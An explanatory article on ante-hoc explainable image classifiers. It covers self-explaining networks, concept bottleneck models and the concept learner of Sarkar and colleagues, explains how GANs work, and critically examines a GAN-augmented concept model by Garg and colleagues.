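# Ante-Hoc Explainable Models Built with Generative Adversarial Networks

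## Background: explanations, classifiers and generative adversarial networks

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "deer" or "pneumonia", to a picture. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples and output a label without giving a reason. The field of explainable artificial intelligence tries to explain these labels. Some of its researchers design the explanation into the classifier before training, and the result is usually called an ante-hoc explainable model. A few of these models produce the explanation using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that learns to make realistic images.

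### What a classifier computes

An image enters the network as an array of numbers, the colour values of its pixels. The backbone, a long stack of layers, turns that array into a much shorter list of numbers, the internal representation. The output layer then gives each class a score:

$$s_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\,h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the $j$-th number in the representation, $w_{kj}$ is its weight for class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights of the backbone and the output layer until the predictions on the labelled examples are close to the labels.

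The last step is only a weighted sum, but the reason for a decision is still hard to read from it when no short list of numbers accounts for that decision. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) reports such a case in a network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network scores each class with a weighted sum of 2,048 numbers. Keeping only the ten with the largest weights lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 58.5%, while removing those ten and keeping all the others still gave 55.2%.

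Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict the network's scores. Each participant saw five of the numbers that the network uses for an unnamed class, shown as pictures with their weights, and picked which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. Participants were right 35.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Wong and colleagues then refitted the output layer to use only 20 to 30 numbers per class. This lowered the network's accuracy by about two percentage points but raised the participants' accuracy to 63.0%.

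Besides being numerous, the numbers in the representation often don't each stand for one thing. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, give the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. If that unit has a high value and carries a large weight for "retriever", a reader learns only that the picture contains a dog, a violin or an ocean. Such units are called polysemantic. A common explanation is that a network represents more properties than a layer has numbers, so the properties have to share numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that networks may represent things for which people have no words.

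### Explaining before and after training

The terms ante-hoc and post-hoc come from legal Latin and mean "before this" and "after this". *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019) uses them to sort explanation methods. A post-hoc explanation is computed for an already trained model, without changing it. An ante-hoc explanation comes from parts that the designer put into the model and trained with it, which the paper describes as "explainability by design".

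Linear regression is one example of an ante-hoc explainable model. Such a model could estimate a patient's blood pressure by multiplying age, body weight and daily salt intake each by a fixed weight, then adding the results and a constant. The salt intake times its weight is exactly what salt contributed to that patient's estimate. The output layer of an image classifier uses the same arithmetic, but the regression has three inputs instead of 2,048, and each of them means something.

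A saliency map is the standard example of a post-hoc explanation for images. It shows how strongly a trained network's score for the winning class would react to a small change in each pixel of one picture. Pixels with a stronger effect appear brighter. Making the map does not change the network. *Explainable AI in radiology* (Neri, Aghakhanyan and colleagues, 2023), a white paper of the Italian radiology society, describes such maps as the common form of post-hoc explanation in medical imaging.

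The saliency map is also a local explanation, meaning that it explains one prediction. A global explanation describes how the whole model behaves. The blood-pressure model provides both, since its weights apply to every patient and multiplying them by one patient's inputs explains that patient's prediction. Post-hoc explanations can also be global. Holzinger and colleagues come close to equating post-hoc with local, but one of their own post-hoc examples, a method called BETA, is designed to explain the behaviour of an entire classifier. Neri and colleagues treat when the explanation enters and how much it covers as separate dimensions, which seems better.

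"Built in" can mean three things. It can mean that the designer planned the explaining part before training began, or that the explaining part and the classifier were trained jointly, so that each shaped the other. It can also mean that the explanation lies on the decision path, the computation that leads from the input to the model's prediction. The blood-pressure model fits all three meanings.

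Even when a model's explanation is planned from the start and trained jointly with the classifier, the model's predictions may not pass through it. *Advancing Ante Hoc Explainable Models through Generative Adversarial Networks* (Garg, Vemuri and Balasubramanian, 2024) describes a classifier whose backbone feeds two branches. One branch computes concepts, which are scores for properties such as "antlers" or "white", and predicts a class from them. The other is an ordinary output layer that produces the label the user receives. Deleting the concept branch after training would leave these labels unchanged. Conversely, a part added for explanation after the backbone is trained can still determine the predictions. Wong and colleagues fitted their sparse output layer this way, and every prediction of the resulting network passes through it.

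### How a GAN works

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN as a contest between two networks, which they compared to counterfeiters and police. The generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$, the noise, and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the training data. Both networks train on the same quantity:

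$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first term is the average, over real images $x$, of the logarithm of the probability that the discriminator assigns to "real". It reaches its maximum, zero, when every real image gets probability 1. The second term is the same average for generated images and the label "fake", and it reaches zero when every generated image gets probability 0 of being real. $V$ is therefore a score for the discriminator. Training changes the discriminator's weights to raise $V$ and the generator's weights to lower it, and the generator can affect only the second term. The problem is called "minimax" because a maximisation is nested inside a minimisation.

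Suppose the fakes become so good that the discriminator can do no better than output ½ for everything. Then $V = 2\log\tfrac12 = -\log 4$, about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that against the best possible discriminator the generator can push $V$ no lower, and that it gets there only if the generated images follow the same distribution as the training images. The proof goes through the best discriminator for a fixed generator, which outputs

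$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated images. Substituting this into $V$ leaves $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference between two distributions that is zero only when they coincide. The further result that training arrives at this point assumes that one can adjust the distribution $p_g$ directly. In practice training adjusts the weights of a network, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs is plain that the convergence result does not then apply.

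Each training step updates the discriminator and then the generator. The program draws a batch of noise and a batch of real images, runs the generator on the noise, and adjusts the discriminator's weights slightly to raise $V$. It then draws fresh noise, generates new images, passes them through the discriminator, and adjusts the generator's weights slightly to lower $V$. The generator never receives real images and learns about them only through the discriminator, which provides information about which changes to a fake would make it score as more real.

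Early in training, the generator's gradient can nearly vanish. The fakes are poor, so the discriminator gives them probabilities near zero, where $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ is almost flat with respect to the discriminator's raw score (the value before it becomes a probability). At $D(G(z)) = 0.01$, the slope has magnitude 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same fixed point and, in this example, a slope of 0.99.

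The original GAN provides no control over what the generator produces. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (Mirza and Osindero, 2014) adds this control by feeding an extra input $y$, such as a class label, to both networks, so that the objective contains $D(x|y)$ and $G(z|y)$. The discriminator needs the label too, because without it a perfect "3" would pass when the request was for a "7". Mirza and Osindero generated handwritten digits by class, but the conditional version scored well below the plain one on their likelihood estimate (132 against 225), and they presented the result as a proof of concept. The extra input can also be part of an image or another kind of data.

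A second variant, *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017), changes the loss. It replaces the discriminator with a critic, which outputs an unbounded score and learns to maximize the gap between its average scores on real and generated images, under a limit on how steeply the score may change between images. The maximum gap equals the Wasserstein, or earth-mover, distance, which is the smallest total of mass times distance moved needed to turn one distribution into the other. This distance shrinks smoothly as the distributions move closer, even when they do not overlap, so it gives the generator a usable gradient where the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives none.

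GANs can be hard to train. *Generative Models* (2026) notes that the loss can rise and fall without indicating whether the images are improving. Training may also diverge. The other standard failure is mode collapse, in which the generator maps all its noise to a few outputs. For example, a GAN trained on handwritten digits might produce only 8s. A milder form, mode dropping, leaves out whole kinds of image while the rest look fine. Both happen because the discriminator judges each fake on its own, so a generator can do well by pushing all its output just past one boundary between "fake" and "real", without covering the variety of the data.

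Arjovsky and colleagues reported that their loss made training steadier and greatly reduced mode dropping, but they conceded that clamping the critic's weights to a narrow range was a bad way to limit it. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that the difficulty lies in the usual losses, not in GANs as such. They trained small networks on images that each combine three digits, giving 1,000 possible kinds. Training with the classic loss diverged when the only penalty was on abrupt changes in the discriminator's output around real images. Adding a second such penalty around generated images made training stable, but the generator produced only 693 of the 1,000 kinds. With their own loss, which keeps both penalties and scores each generated image relative to a real one, the generator produced all 1,000.

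That is a toy problem, although the same loss also worked on photographs of faces. But *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still calls mode collapse the central concern with adversarial training. For explanations, partial collapse may be worse than total collapse. A generator that has dropped white deer, for example, will still produce convincing brown ones, and the viewer cannot tell from the picture that anything is missing.

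### Two jobs for a GAN in an explainable classifier

A network can easily learn ten concept scores that help it classify images but correspond to nothing a person could see. One remedy is to require that the scores hold enough information to rebuild the image. A decoder turns the scores into a picture, and training penalises the squared difference between that picture and the original. A network that compresses its input and then restores it in this way is called an autoencoder. Penalising squared difference pulls the output towards an average, and averages of images are blurry. If the scores record "deer" but not which way the deer faces, the output with the lowest expected penalty is a blurred mix of both directions. In *Image Generation Models*, Shirvani (2026) traces this known weakness in a related family of models.

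A discriminator would classify such a smeared image as fake. Replacing the decoder with a generator and adding a discriminator therefore requires the rebuilt image to look real as well as be close to the original on average. Looking real would not be enough, since a sharp image of a deer facing the wrong way could also pass as real, so Garg and colleagues keep the squared difference in the loss alongside the GAN terms.

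The other job is to produce a counterfactual image, a version of the input changed so that it would belong to another class. Here the generator starts from the input image. Given a chest X-ray with signs of disease, it outputs the same chest without them, while the discriminator compares the result with real scans of healthy people. If training also penalises unnecessary changes, the two images should differ only in the disease. Subtracting one from the other then gives an attribution map, an image-sized array showing how much each region counts as evidence for a class. Holzinger and colleagues point to work by Baumgartner and others that used a Wasserstein GAN to highlight the image areas specific to one class. Attri-Net, a classifier for medical images, computes its prediction from maps of this sort.

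## Learning concepts together with the classifier

The GAN-based classifier of Garg and colleagues adds a discriminator to an earlier model that learned concepts and rebuilt the image from them. The earlier model took ideas from the self-explaining neural network, which learns concepts from images and class labels alone, and the concept bottleneck model, which needs people to label the concepts first.

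### Self-explaining neural networks

A linear model is easy to read but too weak for photographs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, strengthened it in two steps. They let the weights depend on the input, so that a neural network computes new weights for every image. They also replaced the pixels, which mean little individually, with a small number of concept scores. The resulting network gives class $k$ the score

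$$f_k(x) = \sum_i \theta_{ik}(x)\,c_i(x)$$

Here $c_i(x)$ is the score of concept $i$ in image $x$, and $\theta_{ik}(x)$ is the relevance of that concept to class $k$ in that image. The explanation of a prediction lists each concept's score and its relevance to the predicted class.

Suppose such a network has three concepts, which turn out to stand for antlers, brown fur and a blue background. For an image of a deer in a forest, the concept scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. If their relevances to "deer" are 2, 1 and −1, the score for "deer" is 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 2.5. If their relevances to "ship" are −1, −1 and 3, the score for "ship" is −0.9 − 0.8 + 0.3 = −1.4. The network predicts "deer" because its score is higher.

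A photograph of a deer in front of a lake, with its antlers hardly visible, might have concept scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. With the same relevances, "deer" gets −0.2 and "ship" gets 2.1, so the network wrongly predicts "ship". The explanation shows that the error came from the blue background, which added 2.7 to "ship" and took 0.9 away from "deer". Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show a real error of this kind on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. Their network classified a deer as a ship, and a blue background counted against "deer".

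The weak point of the design is that the relevances come from a large neural network of their own. Without further constraints, the network could set one concept to 1 for every image and make its relevance to each class equal to the class score of an ordinary black-box classifier. The formula would still hold, but it would explain nothing. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore added a stability penalty:

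$$L_\theta = \left\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J^c_x(x) \right\rVert$$

The gradient $\nabla_x f$ measures how a class score changes when each pixel changes a little, and $J^c_x$ does the same for the concept scores. If the relevances were fixed numbers, the chain rule would make the two terms equal and the penalty would be zero. When the relevances vary with the image, the product rule leaves the remainder $\sum_i c_i(x)\nabla_x\theta_i(x)$, and the penalty is the size of that remainder. Keeping it small makes the network behave like a linear model near each image. In the forest picture, a small edit that raised the antler score by 0.1 would then raise the "deer" score by about 0.2, because the antler relevance is 2.

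The concepts are also constrained by a decoder, which has to rebuild the image from them, as in any autoencoder. A sparsity term encourages the network to describe each image with few concepts. Nobody names the concepts in advance. To interpret one, a person looks at the training images that score highest for it and decides what they have in common.

On handwritten digits, the stability penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at the strongest setting that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried. On CIFAR-10 the network reached 78.56%, and its concepts mostly followed dominant colours and simple patterns such as stripes. The concept encoder in that experiment had only two convolutional layers, while the relevance network had five, so most of the computing power went into producing relevance scores that the explanation does not account for. For example, a reader learns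 that antlers had a relevance of 2 in a picture, but not why. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, found that learned concepts are often inconsistent between images of the same class and carry over poorly to images of the same classes from a different source.

### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) avoids having to guess what the concepts mean by using ones that doctors and birdwatchers already had. One task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, with ten clinical variables as the concepts, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. The other was to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. A network $g$ predicts the concepts from the image $x$, and a smaller network $f$ predicts the label from those concepts. The full prediction is $f(g(x))$,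 so the image can affect the label only through the concepts.

There are several ways to train the pair. The label network can learn from the true concept labels, independently of $g$, or from the concepts that an already trained $g$ predicts. In joint training, both networks learn at once from a weighted sum of the label error and the concept error, which lets the predicted concepts shift a little if that improves label prediction.

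The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. With grades from 0 to 3, the jointly trained model had a root mean square error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. The jointly trained model misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network and about 24% for models trained in the other two ways.

The main attraction is that a user can correct a concept. If a radiologist notices that the supposed bone spur is an artefact of the X-ray, she can change that one score and the model recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the error on the X-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But corrections slightly increased the error of a joint model trained with too little weight on the concept labels, because its concept scores did not match the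 clinical variables closely enough for true values to improve the label network's predictions.

Koh and colleagues also tested whether networks trained without concept labels learn the doctors' concepts anyway. They tried to predict each clinical variable from a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. The average error was 0.680 for an ordinary network and 0.676 for a self-explaining one, so designing the network to learn concepts brought it essentially no closer to the ones radiologists use. The bottleneck models had errors between 0.53 and 0.54.

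This approach requires concept labels, and at least in the bird data, those labels are not independent of the classes. The attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings. All training images of a species therefore have the same values for the 112 attributes.

One of the comparison models predicted the species directly from the image and learned the concepts as an extra task. It was the most accurate bird classifier in the study, with an error rate of 16.2%, but changing one of its concept scores would have no effect on the predicted species.

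### A concept branch beside the classifier

*A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021; final version at the computer vision conference CVPR, 2022) also puts the concepts on a side branch, and it makes concept labels optional. The aim was to add explanations to any existing backbone with little loss of accuracy and without the heavy relevance network.

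The backbone is ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers. It feeds the same two branches as in the classifier of Garg and colleagues, an ordinary output layer for the label and a concept branch. The concept encoder is a single layer that outputs one number per concept. From these numbers a concept classifier, again a single layer, predicts a class, and a decoder rebuilds the image. All the parts train together on the loss

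$$L = L_C + \alpha L_R + \beta L_F$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of the added terms.

The classification loss $L_C$ compares the output layer's prediction with the true label. Without it, training could produce a network that classifies every input as a cat, because the predictions of the output layer and the concept classifier would then match perfectly.

The reconstruction loss $L_R$ is the decoder's squared error. It encourages the concepts to retain more information about the image than classification requires.

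The fidelity loss $L_F$ penalises disagreement between the concept classifier and the output layer. Without it, the concepts could represent grass and sky well enough to reconstruct much of the image but have little to do with the label. The loss compares the two predictions with each other, not with the true label, so if the output layer classifies a deer as a horse, the concept classifier should do the same.

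The loss can include two more terms. If people have labelled the concepts, $\mu L_E$ penalises the distance between the concept scores and those labels. If they haven't, $\gamma L_{SS}$ can add a task that needs no human labels. The program rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and a small extra classifier predicts the angle from the concept scores. For the prediction to work, the scores must retain some information about shape and orientation, which the class label alone doesn't require.

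After training, the decoder and the rotation classifier are no longer needed. Only the backbone, its output layer and the part that produces the explanation remain, so a prediction takes barely longer than with the backbone alone. Sarkar and colleagues report that training takes about 60% of the space and time a self-explaining network needs, and about 1.5 times what a concept bottleneck model needs. The decoder accounts for the extra space and time compared with the bottleneck model.

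### What the measurements show

Besides CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Sarkar and colleagues used AwA2, a set of 37,322 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, and CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. Their results without concept labels, in percent, were as follows.

| Dataset | Number of concepts | Self-explaining network, accuracy | Sarkar and colleagues, accuracy | Concept accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
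| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 84.50 | 91.68 | 90.86 | 99.11 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 58.55 | 65.09 | 59.73 | 90.22 |
| AwA2 | 85 | 76.41 | 81.04 | 79.29 | 97.84 |
| CUB-200 | 312 | 58.81 | 63.05 | 61.49 | 97.52 |

The new model's 65.09% accuracy on ImageNet comes from the backbone and its output layer alone, as the paper notes, without using the concepts, while the self-explaining network's 58.55% depends on its concepts and relevances. Concept accuracy is a more equal comparison, and by that measure the new model's lead on ImageNet shrinks from 6.5 percentage points to 1.2. The lead may be only 0.2 points, because another table in the paper lists the new model's concept accuracy as 58.73%. On CIFAR-10, the lead in concept accuracy is still more than six points.

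The main table also has no row for a plain ResNet-18, so it doesn't show how the added parts affect accuracy. PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, includes a ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 69.758% on ImageNet, about 4.7 points above the explainable version's 65.09%. Different training recipes could account for part of the gap. But some loss of accuracy would be unsurprising, since the decoder and the concept classifier also influence the shared backbone. Sarkar and colleagues mention that their CIFAR-10 model did slightly better without the decoder.

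A fidelity of 90.22% on ImageNet means that for about one picture in ten, the concept classifier predicts a different class from the label the user receives. For those pictures, the concepts cannot explain the label well.

With concept labels, the backbone's accuracy rose to 85.70% on AwA2 and 65.28% on the birds, beating a concept bottleneck model (81.61% and 64.17%). From the concepts alone, the model reached 83.30% on AwA2, still better than the bottleneck model, but 62.59% on the birds, which is worse. Rotation prediction changed little. On ImageNet it lowered accuracy from 65.09% to 64.84% and raised concept accuracy to 60.28%, a gain of either 0.55 or 1.55 points depending on which of the two tables has the right starting value.

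Sarkar and colleagues then tested whether the strongest concepts matter. They scaled each image's concept scores to between 0 and 1, set every score above a threshold to zero, and had the concept classifier predict from the remaining scores. Its accuracy fell from 90.86% to 43.19% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.73% to 34.52% on ImageNet. The self-explaining network's accuracy fell less, from 84.50% to 66.57% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.55% to 43.91% on ImageNet. Sarkar and colleagues interpret the larger drop as a sign of more faithful explanations. The drop shows that the concept classifier relies on the high scores, but the label the user receives would have stayed the same. The size of the drop also depends on how many concepts exceed the threshold, which can differ between models. A control that removes the same number of weak concepts would make the comparison more convincing.

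The evidence for the decoder is more limited. Sarkar and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model without it and showed the highest-scoring images for each concept. The images for one concept mostly show the same kind of thing when the model is trained with the decoder, but look like a random mixture when it is trained without it. They don't report accuracy for this comparison or measure how uniform the concepts are.

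In theory, a decoder can guarantee something, though it has to rebuild the right thing. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, consider a decoder that rebuilds the backbone's internal representation from the concepts. Let $E_{\text{rec}}$ be its typical error. If one feeds the rebuilt representation to the original output layer, the class scores will be off by some typical amount $E_{\text{pred}}$. And let $E_{\text{best}}$ be the smallest error that any classifier could achieve when predicting the original scores from these concepts. Then

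$$E_{\text{best}} \le E_{\text{pred}} \le K\,E_{\text{rec}}$$

where $K$ limits how fast the output layer's scores can change as the representation changes. With $K = 3$ and a reconstruction error of 0.1, the concepts determine the class scores to within 0.3 on average (as a root mean square). Good reconstruction therefore ensures that the concepts have kept what the prediction needs.

Sarkar and colleagues' decoder reconstructs pixels, so this bound does not apply to it. Pixel error can be small even when the decisive detail is missing. For example, a deer's antlers cover a small part of a photograph, so leaving them out adds little to the pixel error if the decoder gets the grass right. Only the fidelity loss in their model directly counters such omissions.

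The appendix compares the concepts with two post-hoc methods. LIME finds the regions that matter for a prediction by testing altered copies of the image, and Grad-CAM makes a coarse heat map from the gradients in a late layer. Sarkar and colleagues modified each image according to its explanation and measured the model's accuracy on the modified images. On CIFAR-10, LIME scored 34.23% and Grad-CAM 76.91%, against a concept accuracy of 90.86%. On ImageNet, LIME scored 29.39% and Grad-CAM 47.48%, against a concept accuracy of 59.73%.

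This comparison is biased in favour of the concepts. The concept classifier was trained on concept scores, which are exactly the inputs it gets in the test. The backbone was trained on whole photographs, so it may misclassify a photograph with parts removed even if the explanation picked out the right parts. The test therefore cannot show whether low accuracy on such images comes from a bad explanation or from the unfamiliar input.

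### Ten concepts for ten classes

Sarkar and colleagues note that on CIFAR-10 each concept fits a single class. The images with the highest scores for one concept are nearly all cats, and those for another are nearly all frogs. They attribute this to the dataset, whose classes share few higher-level properties. On ImageNet they found concepts that several classes share, such as one for tigers, cheetahs and cats.

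A simpler explanation is that the model had ten concepts and CIFAR-10 has ten classes. The concept encoder is a single layer on the same representation as the output layer, so it could learn the same weights. Each concept score would then be a class score, and the explanation for a prediction of "cat" would just be a high score for cat. The concept classifier would only have to pick the highest score, so the fidelity loss would be zero and concept accuracy would equal the model's accuracy.

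Only the reconstruction loss penalizes this solution, since ten class scores contain little information about what a particular photograph looks like. The strength of the penalty depends on its weight $\alpha$. The measured 99.11% fidelity and 90.86% concept accuracy are close to what a plain copy of the class scores would produce, so they aren't evidence that the concepts are anything more. The test that zeroes strong concepts isn't evidence either, because deleting the cat score would ruin the prediction of "cat" whether or not it explained anything. On ImageNet, a copy is impossible because a hundred concepts have to serve a thousand classes. That is also where concept accuracy falls more than five points below accuracy.

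The concepts did not match the classes exactly, however. Sarkar and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 models with 5 and 15 concepts, and a concept for deer appeared only in the model with 15. If each of the ten concepts in the main model fits one class and none fits deer, at least one other class must have two. The model with 15 had two concepts each for horses, trucks and cars. Some of the extra concepts therefore duplicated classes, when they could have represented properties that several classes share, such as hooves or wheels. Accuracy barely changed (91.51% with 5 concepts, 91.68% with 10 and 91.58% with 15), but it comes from the backbone, so it does not show which number of concepts gives the best explanation.

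Sarkar and colleagues criticise the self-explaining network because one of its CIFAR-10 concepts scores highest on images of aeroplanes and a horse. If that concept represents open sky, it should include both. Requiring a concept's top images to look alike tends to favour concepts that correspond to single classes, but a property shared across classes is more useful for explaining why the network chose one class over another.

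In any model of this type, it is hard to stop the classes from shaping the concepts to some extent. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) points out that when there are no concept labels, the class labels act as weak supervision for the concepts. On AwA2, the distance between the concept scores and the animals' labelled attributes was 0.99 for the self-explaining network, 0.97 for the model of Sarkar and colleagues without concept labels, and 0.89 for the same model with labels. Without labels, their model was only slightly closer to the human attributes than the self-explaining network, even though some of its concepts looked right, including one for long necks.

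### Concept learners since 2025

Several newer models keep a pretrained backbone fixed and learn the concepts and a classifier on top of it. Unlike the model of Sarkar and colleagues, they do not train the backbone jointly with the concepts and classifier. Every prediction passes through the concept layer, which removes the separate route to the label in Sarkar and colleagues' model.

In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) treat each concept as a switch that is on or off. Each concept also has an embedding, a list of 128 numbers describing how it looks in the current image. A small network turns the embedding into a weight for each class, and a class's score is the sum of its weights from the concepts that are on. The decoder rebuilds the image from the embeddings of those concepts. Training also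 encourages each concept to be on in only a fraction of the images.

With a ResNet-18 backbone and 15 concepts, this model scored 81.33% on CIFAR-10. A black-box classifier scored 81.50% and a self-explaining network 75.60%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the model scored 57.92% with only 20 concepts, compared with 59.51% for the black box and 43.46% for the self-explaining network. These figures are not comparable with those of Sarkar and colleagues, who trained the whole backbone on each dataset.

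Some of the CIFAR-10 concepts still match single classes, such as horses and trucks. Others stand for dark or light backgrounds, which several classes share. In one example, the model recognises a cat by its face and the black background. The background may be a poor reason for the classification, but a user would want to know that the model relies on it. CIFAR-100 has more classes than the model has concepts, and many of the concepts match broader groups such as flowers, large carnivores and aquatic animals.

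De Santis and colleagues also tested the concepts on 72 people, who saw images that belonged to one concept and had to spot the image that didn't belong or choose another that did. Participants did clearly better with the new concepts than with those of BotCL, a concept learner from 2023. However, each of the fifteen concepts has an embedding of 128 numbers as well as an on-off value, and the class weights depend on these embeddings, which contain 1,920 numbers in total. A user who reads "truck: on, weight 2" sees the sum but not what in the embedding made the weight 2. The self-explaining network had the same limitation.

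Another approach discovers concepts first and then treats them like labelled ones. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) names each discovered concept and uses a model to mark which pictures in a 25-image grid contain it. The resulting images, around 1,000 per concept, are used to train a concept layer like that of Koh and colleagues, followed by a linear classifier that uses few concepts per class. A concept's meaning then depends on how accurately the model marked the images, rather than on a reader's guess from a few top images.

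*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to fix the number of concepts in advance. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the backbone's representation as a long list of candidate concepts, only a few of which are active at a time. A black-box classifier trained on the same backbone serves as the teacher. In each round, the method finds the images where the concepts chosen so far are worst at reproducing the teacher's output. Within those images, it finds the regions that matter for the teacher's output but not for the current concepts, and collects the candidates that are active there. It then adds the candidate that best accounts for the remaining error. The rounds end when the accuracy is close enough to the teacher's or new concepts stop helping.

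Stammer and colleagues report that this approach needed fewer concepts than other methods that don't use concept labels, on six image and two text datasets, with accuracy close to the teacher's. For tasks with many classes, though, the selection may start with one class-specific concept per class. Such a concept might be a distinctive part, like a particular petal shape, or it might merely represent the class itself. To tell which, Stammer and colleagues suggest generating or editing images to test what a concept responds to, such as colour or shape, and having a person check the resulting names. This is feasible for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands.

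## Adding a GAN to the concept learner

This family of classifiers used a generative model before the GAN was added. An early draft of the concept learner, *Inducing Semantic Grouping of Latent Concepts for Explanations* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021), rebuilt the images with a variational autoencoder. For each concept, a network computes a mean and spread from the image, and the concept score is drawn at random from the normal distribution with those values. The final version uses an ordinary decoder, which Garg and colleagues replaced with a GAN while keeping the rest of the model. They presented the work in early 2024 at two workshops of AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, and claim that adversarial training improves both the concepts and the classification.

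### One batch through the model

In one of the CIFAR-10 settings, a batch has 32 images, and each image gets ten concept scores and five noise values. An image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. The backbone turns these numbers into the internal representation, from which the output layer computes ten class scores. The user receives the label of the class with the highest score.

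The concept encoder computes ten concept scores from the same representation, so the scores for the batch form a table with 32 rows and 10 columns. The concept classifier predicts a class from each row.

The program then draws five random numbers per image from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and appends them to the concept scores. The generator turns each resulting row of 15 numbers into an image using deconvolution layers. Each layer spreads a small grid of numbers over a larger one, until the grid is the size of the original image. In the conditional version, the generator also receives the true class label.

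The discriminator receives the 32 originals and the 32 rebuilt images. Garg and colleagues built it by adding a few layers to VGG, an older type of image classifier, so that it classifies images as "real" or "fake". They tried versions with 8, 11 and 19 layers.

After training, the model classifies a photograph without the generator, the discriminator, the noise or the true label. The GAN can therefore improve an explanation only by changing what the backbone and the concept encoder learn.

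### The loss and the joint update

All the parts train on one loss:

$$L = \alpha L_C + \beta L_R + \gamma L_F + \delta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \delta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,n}[\log(1-D(G(c(x),n)))]$$

The first three terms are the classification, reconstruction and fidelity losses of the earlier model. The last two terms are the GAN objective, in which the generator $G$ takes the concept scores $c(x)$ as input in addition to the noise $n$. Garg and colleagues call the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ "arbitrary" and give no values for them.

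Different parts of the model should push the GAN terms in opposite directions. Suppose the discriminator gives a real deer photograph a probability of 0.9 of being real and the rebuilt one 0.2. The two terms add up to $\log 0.9 + \log(1 - 0.2)$, or about −0.33. The discriminator should raise this sum towards zero by separating the images better, while the generator, the concept encoder and the backbone should lower it by making the rebuilt deer more convincing. If the discriminator gave the rebuilt image a probability of 0.5 instead, the sum would fall to about −0.80.

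But the equation is written as a single quantity to minimise, with no exception for the discriminator. If the discriminator also minimised it, it would learn to give real photographs probabilities near 0 and rebuilt ones probabilities near 1, the wrong way round. The loss would also have no lower limit, because the logarithm of a number goes to minus infinity as the number approaches zero. The equation is most likely shorthand for the usual minimax problem.

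The description of the training step does not resolve the question. Goodfellow and colleagues train the discriminator and the generator in turns. During the discriminator's turn, GAN code usually "detaches" the fake image, treating it as fixed pixels so that only the discriminator's weights change. Garg and colleagues write that they do not detach it, so the gradients pass through the discriminator into the generator, and the program then updates both.

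A single joint training step can work if the program flips the sign of the gradient between the two networks, but the paper doesn't mention doing this. Without the flip or a separate generator update, both networks would optimize the same objective. If the discriminator were learning correctly, the generator would learn to make its fakes easier to detect, for example by putting the same odd texture in every picture.

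Such a mistake might not show in the results. Both reported measures are classification accuracies. The paper lists higher-quality images among its contributions, but it contains no generated images and no numerical measure of image quality. There does not seem to be any public code that would show how the update works.

### Does the noise help?

Garg and colleagues write that the GAN provides "a substantially broader spectrum for the concepts to be learnt from". An ordinary GAN's generator receives only noise, but theirs also receives concept scores. They reason that this enlarges the space of inputs, which helps the generator rebuild the image. They conjecture that better rebuilding then leads the encoder to produce more informative concepts.

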